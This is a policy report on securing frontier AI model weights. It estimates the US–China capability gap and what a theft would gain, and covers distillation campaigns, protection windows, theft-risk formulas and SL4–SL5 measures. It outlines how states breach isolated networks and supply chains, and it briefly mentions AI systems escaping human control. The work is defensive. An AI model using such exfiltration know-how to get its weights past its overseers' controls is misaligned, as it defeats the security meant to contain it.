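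The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar statistical method but keeps some of its tests secret so that developers cannot train for them. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at hacking and found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

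In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to early results for Kimi K3.

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | About 8 |
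| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | About 6 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Some measures show almost no gap between American and Chinese models, but a small gap in scores can hide a large gap in ability. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a well-known set of science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93, but on a secret test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview 80.

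The measured gap between models in hacking ability depends heavily on the test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which models had to build an attack on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 tasks. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3, which it announced in August, came closer to US models. It slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but scored 54 percent to Mythos 5's 78 percent at exploiting them, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

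In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. That is only slightly less than six months, and UK AISI had already measured a gap of that size. The gap could also widen again. A week after the committees' report, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

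All these estimates measure past gaps, but a thief gains the time it would have needed to match the stolen model, and that time has to be forecast. By extending past trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its release, roughly twice the past gap measured for Kimi K3. Published comparisons also leave out unreleased models. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that Z.ai releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. A spy who stole an unreleased model could therefore gain those months on top of the public gap.

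### What one theft gains

Suppose the best models of two countries improve at the same speed and the rival is seven months behind. The rival steals the leader's newest model and can run it but not improve it. The gap falls to zero on the day of the theft, then grows by a month every month as the leader keeps improving its models. The rival's own researchers match the stolen model after seven months, and from then on the theft makes no difference. Over those seven months, the rival is on average three and a half months closer to the leader than it would have been without the theft.

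A rival that can build on the stolen model does better. If it then keeps pace with the leader, the leader permanently loses its lead. More likely, the rival will advance more slowly than it did before the theft, because once it has caught up, it has less proven work to copy. At half the leader's speed, it would take fourteen months to fall seven months behind again.

| Months after the theft | Gap without a theft | Rival can only run the model | Rival builds on it at half the leader's speed | Rival builds on it at the leader's speed |
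|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The stolen files do not contain the training data or the code that produced the model, but a skilled company can still do a lot with a finished model. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Interconnects reports that Z.ai improved it only through more post-training, the stage in which a model imitates good answers and earns rewards for solving problems. GLM's score at exploiting software flaws rose in two months from the 21 percent reported by CAISI to the 54 percent reported by Z.ai, though differences in how they ran the test may explain part of the rise. Z.ai could presumably improve stolen weights in the same way, but it might gain less because a leading American model will already have had a lot of post-training.

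Training the next generation from scratch takes far more computing power, which is what a Chinese thief would most lack. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Brookings also describes Chinese AI companies, especially startups, as short of chips and capital. After Kimi K3's release, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of a news report.

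These limits apply to companies, but the thief would be a state, which could pool the chips of several companies, or smuggle and rent more, if it thought the stolen model important enough. Epoch AI thinks China's chip shortage will probably last two or three years and is much less sure about the period after that.

### When the models do the research

The example so far assumes that people do most of the research. Under automated AI R&D, AI systems would do most of the work of improving AI, so stolen weights would also supply research labour. The amount would depend on how many chips the thief has. A 100,000-chip cluster can run about 6,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, so a 10,000-chip cluster can run about 600. The copies also need chips for their experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that experiments already take most of AI companies' computing budgets. A thief with a tenth of the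 chips would therefore have fewer copies doing research and less computing power for their experiments.

Suppose a new model triples the leader's research speed. The rival steals it and, with fewer chips, only doubles its own. After a year, the rival is where the leader was four months earlier. Without the theft, at its old speed, it would have been more than ten months behind. The theft has therefore gained the rival about six months, and that gain is still growing. A thief who could only run the model would have lost the whole gain by month seven.

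The contrast is smaller if the rival soon builds a model that speeds up its own research. If it does this seven months after the leader and also doubles its research speed, the theft's value settles at a little under five months rather than disappearing. The theft let the rival speed up earlier, and the rival keeps what it learned in the meantime.

In both cases the rival still falls behind after the theft, because the leader has more chips. A rival with as many chips as the leader and equal skill in using them would stay level. Chip limits and weight security therefore support each other, because weight security prevents the sudden jump a theft would give the rival, and chip limits slow the rival's progress if a theft does happen.

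It is uncertain how close this situation is. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI was at most noticeably speeding up its developers' research, and expected that to change within a few years. This judgement may already be out of date.

### Distillation

Even SL5 protection for the weights would not stop distillation, which needs only a model's answers. The most detailed official account is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around bans on Chinese users through a grey market of intermediaries, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of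 developers to save money.

The agencies judge that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered or ran the campaigns. The agencies also describe distillation as the core of the companies' work.

The advisory gives readers few ways to check these claims, and at least one detail cannot be right. The agencies list a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, so it could have influenced only the last stages of training. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have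 also made.

Beijing denied the US distillation allegations, and a foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as common practice everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*.

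The ministry had answered an earlier accusation about Kimi K3 in much the same way. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. That argument has some force because developers routinely distil their own models, but it doesn't address the charge that the companies used false accounts to distil other developers' models.

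It is harder to establish how much ability distillation transfers than whether it happens. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with small models trained on its answers. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a student model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold on a broad range of abilities, but probably not by the tenfold that would make up for the shortage of chips.

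*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, argues that companies would be unlikely to distill other companies' models if doing so didn't help them. Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Lambert estimated that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek had used only about 6.4 billion tokens to train R1 to imitate good answers. But the effort companies put into distillation doesn't show how much it improves their models. CNAS accepts that measuring the improvement directly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

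Some developers think the importance of distillation is exaggerated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Lambert also doubts that distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress, since a company cannot distil the practice environments its models learn in or the software that runs them. According to CNAS, distillation could help even with reinforcement learning, because a developer can ask a stronger model to grade the attempts of the model being trained. This is valuable for long programming tasks where right and wrong answers are hard to tell apart.

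Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months and a lot of money, but not enough for them to catch up with American developers. Stolen weights would be a much better source of training data. Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning from users, but a thief could read all of it. The thief could also generate as much training data as its chips allowed, and the developer couldn't stop this by closing an account.

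The agencies recommend that developers make distillation harder by looking for suspicious accounts, sharing information about them, and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. A developer can also keep its best model for internal use, which prevents outsiders from distilling it but does not stop a spy from stealing its weights.

### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than weights, and a rival can apply them to every model it builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can keep weights in one place, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass one on, and an alarm triggered by terabytes leaving the network would detect none of these.

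They identified 44 ways an attacker could get at insights, in nine categories, compared with 38 for weights in RAND's earlier report. They also propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The main principle at every level is to divide knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight and one compromised employee can give away only part of it.

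The first two levels mostly extend ordinary business security and the rule that people see only the information they need. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, divided networks, and controls on insiders and suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, which are meant to stop capable states, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of this could require government help and years of preparation.

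Those restrictions could shorten the lead they are meant to protect, since researchers who can't talk freely repeat each other's mistakes. If the restrictions slowed research by 10 percent, a developer would lose more than a month of progress every year. That would be hard to justify with a lead of five or six months, unless the protected methods would otherwise leak quickly. A developer could lose less time by putting only its few most valuable insights at the higher levels.

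### Hiring, publication and independent discovery

Knowledge can also spread without theft. Researchers take what they know to new jobs, and they talk to friends at other companies. At present this probably favours the United States, because American companies pay more and, according to Epoch AI, most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. If many experienced staff moved to China instead, that would help China even if nothing were stolen.

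Rivals can also get a start from published work, and sometimes just from the news that something succeeded. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that models could be trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies did the same within months, some with a fraction of the computing power. They could have used stolen weights immediately, but without them they had to find out what worked and then train a model, and training alone can take three months.

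Rivals can also buy training data and practice environments. The House committees found that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models, and Lambert has heard that Chinese developers buy many of the same practice environments that American developers buy. Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries, and Lambert describes Z.ai as probably more efficient with its computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese companies often publish their methods and weights, so American developers can learn from them too, and some of this exchange leaves the gap unchanged.

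### When weight security decides the lead

Weight security matters most to a lead when a theft would give the rival something it could not soon get another way. The strongest case is a model that a developer uses for its own research and has not released. Outsiders cannot distil it, and it may be months ahead of anything on sale. If the model does much of the developer's research and the rival has enough chips to run thousands of copies, a single theft could remove most of the lead and leave the rival permanently closer. SL5 would then be very valuable, provided the developer also guarded the methods it used to build the model.

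SL5 preserves much less of the lead when the model has been released and people still have to improve it. In the earlier illustration, state-level security cut the chance of theft by a state from 60 percent to 10 percent. If the rival can only run the stolen model, and the theft narrows the gap by three and a half months on average, the 50-point cut preserves about 1.75 months of lead for seven months. If distillation and leaked methods have already reduced the gap to three and a half months, the cut preserves about 0.9 months of lead for half as long.

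SL5 for weights alone does little to preserve a lead over a state that has many chips and an informant on the research team, because that state can take the methods and train its own model. Some SL5 measures, such as vetting staff, would make the informant's work harder, but a developer can secure its weights and still let researchers discuss their best ideas over insecure channels. A rival with very few chips could use a stolen model for spying or sabotage but could not run enough copies to threaten the lead, so the reason to protect the weights from it would be to prevent weaponization.

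## How long must weights stay secret for each goal?

A security level specifies which attackers a developer should be able to stop, but not for how long. The protection window is the period during which a given set of weights must stay secret to meet a given goal. It opens when the first usable copy exists and closes when stealing the weights would no longer give the thief anything that matters for that goal.

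For lead denial, how long the weights must stay secret depends on how soon the rival would have an equally good model of its own. Each month of secrecy reduces by a month the time the rival could save by stealing them. Newer models also make the stolen one less useful. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a year-old model can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest one can.

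A model that can coach a beginner through making a pathogen can still do so after ten better models have come out. To prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals, its weights must therefore stay secret until such a group could download an equally able model or train one cheaply, or until defences have made the ability much less dangerous. Only defences reduce the danger. In the other two cases, secrecy stops helping because the group no longer needs to steal the weights.

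| | Lead denial | Non-state misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The window closes when | The rival can match the model itself | Free or cheap models match every dangerous ability, or defences blunt those abilities |
| Effect of newer models | They make the stolen one less valuable | None, unless defenders put them to good use |
| Likely length | Months, roughly the size of the lead | From months to many years, depending on the ability |

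If the goal is to stop states from weaponizing a model, its weights must stay secret from each state until that state can build or download a model that works as well for that purpose, which happens at a different time for each state.

At present, the misuse window for hacking may be about as short as the lead window, since open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. But open-weight models do not catch up on every ability at once. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short hacking tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only one nearly seven months older. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A thief who wanted to run whole attacks automatically would still have had good reason to steal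 a closed model.

For simpler crimes, the weights of some recent models no longer need to stay secret, because criminals can use open-weight models instead. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions that showed little skill. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine.

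These figures don't apply to biology. If open-weight developers left dangerous biological material out of their training data, an old closed model could remain the best available source of help for years.

### How abilities spread

Even if nobody published weights, more groups could eventually train a dangerous model themselves. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and training methods. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect lets each developer get a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by 2021 the leaders had moved on to harder problems.

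The access effect limits the misuse window, but estimates of its speed differ widely. Suppose a dangerous model costs $500 million to train today, and a criminal syndicate could spend $1 million, RAND's ceiling for an OC3 operation. If the training cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the syndicate can afford to train such a model after ln 500 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years until training costs $1 million |
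|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 5.7 |
| 20-fold | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 |
| 200-fold | 1.2 |

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours restraining AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a best guess of 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2-fold and 200-fold. Epoch AI thinks the yearly fall is several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

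A small group would probably have to wait longer than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new network design (the transformer) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so someone with $1 million would get less out of them than a large company. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the progress, and a small group might not have that data. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods.

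Open-weight releases are therefore likely to close the misuse window long before terrorists can train a model of their own. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it noted that developers often tune small models to the tests. The largest open models need much more hardware. Sixteen data-centre chips can hold Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends at least 64, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the prices used earlier. A small extremist cell would probably have to rent the chips or wait for a smaller model.

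### The adaptation buffer

Society can prepare for a dangerous AI ability in the time between its discovery and its spread to malicious actors. Pilz and colleagues call this time the critical period. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls it an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed keeping dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

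Toner distinguishes between tracking the most capable models and controlling a fixed capability. A government can find out who is building the best model by watching a few huge data centres, because the best model always takes a great deal of computing power. Stopping anyone from getting AI help with making smallpox is harder, because a model with that ability becomes cheaper to build every year. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch everyone who owns enough soil. Controls on a fixed capability would therefore become more intrusive and less effective over time.

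Toner therefore wants to use the buffer to strengthen defences by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and helping power and water companies prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Governments could lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the spread of an ability, or by forecasting it earlier so that work can start sooner. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* for reducing the harm caused by a given spread of AI abilities, since the spread gets harder to control as more developers appear.

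Weight security fits this strategy well, because a theft can end the buffer without warning. Toner objects to relying on weight security indefinitely, but not to weight security itself. Uren is more pessimistic and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University adds that nuclear controls were enormously costly and were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. These are good arguments against expecting secrecy to last, but even a six-month delay can help a lot if defenders use it.

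One reply to Toner is that defenders will always have better models than attackers. Toner thinks this advantage will help in some cases, but does not want to rely on it. Pilz and colleagues argue that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

Barnett disagrees more fundamentally and wants governments to preserve their ability to stop the training of models that could cause a catastrophe or help build others that could. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train such a model, but a thief needs only a few to run it, so controlling the model after training would require monitoring even small clusters. Toner's argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control, and Toner admits that adaptation may fail even against misuse if several new threats arrive within a few years.

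Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a developer that gives selected defenders early access to a model and publishes it after a time τ. Suppose defenders finish their protections at an average rate μ, and capable attackers obtain an equivalent model at an average rate λ. The chance that defenders finish before the attackers have one and before publication is

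μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. With τ set to one year, the defenders succeed about 70 percent of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, the chance falls to 11 percent, and postponing publication forever would barely improve it. Commey chose these numbers for illustration, and real ones are scarce. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that sorts software flaws found with AI and passes them to defenders, but Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for how quickly the flaws are fixed.

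### Can rules on open-weight release buy time?

Open-weight releases usually end the misuse window, so delaying them could lengthen it. After announcing GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days to publish the largest version's weights. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3, and DeepSeek published R1's weights the day it announced the model.

Developers could also refuse to publish the most dangerous models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it after further training, so its developer would have to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed model. An article in Tech Policy Press argues against banning open models and for giving their developers a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and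 Reddel in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, argues for a combination of technical safeguards, standards and preparation by society.

Safeguards inside the model delay a determined group only briefly, since the group can remove them, though Commey assumes that they still discourage casual misuse. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should delay the group longer, because it would have to find that material and train the model on it.

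Any rule also has to cover nearly every developer close to the frontier, because a single release ends the period in which attackers lack such weights. If a rule had stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 in June 2026, attackers would have had to wait only until late July for the weights of Kimi K3, which beat every earlier open-weight model at building exploits. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push users towards Chinese models. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls have to work at chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Controls on chips might slow the training of the next model, but as Commey observes, they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

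A rule that worked would make weight security more important. If every developer agreed to withhold a dangerous ability for five years, stealing a closed model might be the only way to get that ability, so developers would have to guard the weights for all five years.

### How the risk of theft builds up

The longer a window lasts, the more chances thieves have. Suppose thieves succeed at a constant average rate of λ a year. If we divide a window of *T* years into *n* short periods, the chance of theft in each is about λ*T*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − λ*T*/*n*)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*T*). The chance of at least one theft is therefore

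P = 1 − e^(−λ*T*)

The risk of theft depends only on the attacker's rate of success multiplied by the time available, so a weak attacker with a long time can be as dangerous as a strong attacker with a short time. The following rates are invented, and security is the same throughout.

| Thieves and goal | Rate per year (λ) | Window (*T*) | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state, lead denial | 0.5 | 6 months | 22% |
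| Criminals, misuse | 0.05 | 6 months | 2% |
| Criminals, misuse | 0.05 | 3 years | 14% |
| Criminals, misuse | 0.05 | 8 years | 33% |

The state's rate is ten times the criminals', so the risks are equal when the criminals have ten times as long as the state, or five years. Lead denial is therefore harder if the misuse window is three years, but preventing misuse is harder if the window is eight years, even though the criminals are much weaker than the state.

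A developer can also start from the chance of theft it will accept, P*, and hold the yearly rate of theft to −ln(1 − P*) / *T*. If P* is 10 percent, the rate can be at most 0.21 a year over the six-month window, so the developer has to cut the state's rate by a little over half. Over the eight-year window, the rate can be at most 0.013 a year, so it has to cut the criminals' rate by almost three quarters. The larger cut may still be cheaper, since stopping criminals takes less elaborate security.

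Onward transfer makes the misuse goal harder still. If each theft by a state has a 14 percent chance of putting the weights in the hands of terrorists or criminals, such transfers add 0.5 × 0.14, or 0.07, to the yearly rate of 0.05. The risk over three years then rises from 14 to 30 percent, which is more than the risk to the lead. The 30 percent figure is slightly too high, because some transfers would happen after the window had closed.

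### Why the rate will not stay constant

Big thefts take preparation, and a spy service may spend months studying a developer and recruiting someone inside, so its chance of success starts low and then rises. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out, can represent this by changing the formula to 1 − e^(−(λ*T*)^*k*). With *k* = 1 the rate is constant, and with a higher *k* it rises over time. For the state in the table, setting *k* to 2 cuts the six-month risk from 22 to 6 percent but raises the three-year risk from 78 to 89 percent. If attackers do need that long to prepare, the simple formula gives too high a risk for short windows and too low a risk for long ones.

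The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to preparation. AI is making hackers more capable, and one newly discovered flaw in common software can expose several developers on the same day. Commey's model leaves out such shared shocks, and the paper suggests a Weibull curve as one possible improvement. The rate may also fall, because a state will probably lose interest in a model as it ages and a developer may keep improving its defences. Nobody can measure these effects, because no theft of a frontier developer's secret weights has been publicly confirmed.

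### A two-year standard

Few proposals say how long security should hold, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has suggested that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. Greenblatt roughly equates this with SL5 and thinks developers might need something stronger soon afterwards, in case a state makes an unprecedented effort.

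A critic with experience in formal security work doubted that anyone could meet this standard. The critic initially read "top-priority" as meaning one of the Chinese state's three main goals, as important as its own survival. Greenblatt explained that it meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year. The critic still thought it unreasonable to expect two years of protection for a file in use, and said that RAND's measures don't address standard spying techniques. The critic also predicted that companies would refuse the isolation and supply-chain controls, then adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent.

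The prediction about companies raises doubt about whether they will adopt the standard, but it isn't an argument against setting one. Two years is longer than any lead Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models, so the standard is more than long enough for denying rivals a lead. It may be too short for preventing misuse. At a constant rate, a 10 to 20 percent risk over two years becomes 23 to 43 percent over five. A developer that expects a dangerous ability to stay rare for five years would need to specify a much lower yearly risk, or reduce the risk by taking the weights out of use.

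### Retired, copied and unreleased weights

Developers usually retire a model because they have a better one. By then a rival state may gain little from stealing it, but a terrorist could gain as much as before. A developer should therefore keep protecting a retired model until it has checked that open-weight models can do the same dangerous things or that defences against them are in place. This could take a long time, and the developer may hold the weights throughout. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

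Retired weights are easier to protect because nobody needs to run them. A developer can encrypt them, store them on drives with no network connection, and divide the key among several people. If it has no reason to keep them, it can delete them. Barnett points out that a government may be unable to prove to another government that it has deleted every copy of a model. A developer's task is easier because it only has to satisfy itself, but it needs a reliable list of its copies. The list should include backups, compressed versions and the intermediate copies saved during training, since one saved late in training may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

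Cloud partners add to the risk because each may hold copies in its own data centres. If three companies each face an independent theft rate of 0.05 a year, the combined rate is 0.15, and the chance of theft over three years is 36 percent, compared with 14 percent for one company. Extra copies give thieves more places to try even if the sites share staff or software, in which case their risks are not independent. Contracts should require partners to delete their copies when they stop serving a model and to let the developer verify the deletion.

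An unreleased model needs protection from the moment it becomes useful, which may be before training ends. If a developer finishes a model four months before release, and open-weight models match it five months after release, the misuse window lasts at least nine months. The first four months may be the most dangerous for both goals, because the rival has the most time to gain, outsiders cannot yet distil the model, and researchers may be running versions with weaker safeguards. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation identified an unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Nobody had stolen that model, but the incident shows that a model can be dangerous before the public knows it exists.

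Keeping an ability secret can also waste part of the adaptation buffer, because defenders can't prepare for an ability they don't know about. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to share with governments what they learn about dangerous abilities. A developer can do that before release, without giving anyone a copy of the weights, by describing the ability or by letting a few trusted defenders use the model on the developer's servers.

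## What would stop a top intelligence service, and how close are developers?

At SL3, a developer still assumes that its chips and security software mostly do what their makers promise. At SL4, RAND tells developers to trust neither software nor general-purpose hardware at critical points, because a leading intelligence service may have ways to defeat both that are years ahead of public knowledge. Such a service can also have many zero-days at once, so RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

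### What the higher levels add

Criminals have some of the abilities in the last column, but only states have them at a scale that justifies the cost of defending against them.

| | SL3 | SL4 and SL5 | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Dedicated, monitored machines for the weights | Isolated storage at SL4, no outside connection at SL5 | Zero-days in large numbers |
| Outgoing data | Software that hinders copying | Hardware that caps the rate | Intruders who stay hidden for months |
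| Chips | Careful buying | Chips that keep the weights encrypted outside themselves | Control of the server that runs the model |
| Staff | A programme to detect insiders | Integrity tests at SL4, supervision of everyone at SL5 | Planted agents |
| Suppliers | As secure as the developer | Code audits at SL4, only the most reliable suppliers at SL5 | Equipment rigged before delivery |
| Building | Guards, locks and sweeps for devices | More guards, and protection against stray signals | Eavesdropping and armed raids |

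An isolated network keeps out most hackers, however many software flaws they know, because they cannot reach it. States, however, have broken into isolated networks. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into isolated computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on USB drives, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. Stealing model weights would take more than getting a small program like Stuxnet in, because the thief would also have to get terabytes of data out.

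The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small networks inside a larger isolated one. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody notices.

To make the theft of a 2.8-terabyte model, the size of Kimi K3, take two years, the period in Greenblatt's proposed standard, a developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 44 kilobytes a second. At four bytes a token, that is 11,000 tokens a second. A 100,000-chip cluster running 6,000 copies could then send out fewer than two tokens a second per copy, which is slower than most people read. If several sites hold the model, they have to share the limit, because a thief could take a different part from each.

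A company could hardly serve millions of customers that way, but it could still do research by keeping most of the text inside the enclave, for example by deleting a model's step-by-step reasoning before an answer leaves. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

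An intruder who controls a server might also read the weights from its memory while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the AI chip, which runs only authorized code and encrypts whatever it sends out. Current chips fall short of what SL5 needs. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial chip makers do not promise protection against physical attack. An intruder might also get the weights out by combining several operations that are each authorized.

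A state can attack the equipment itself. In 1984, American investigators found Soviet bugs in electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. The bugs had been picking up what staff typed and transmitting it by radio. Ordinary electronics also give off faint signals that can reveal data. Rooms built to the draft standard have radio shielding, filtered power, no wireless devices and normally no windows. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, strong enough to cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

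An equipment supplier is a risk because a state may secretly own it. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that one rigged device does not expose the traffic.

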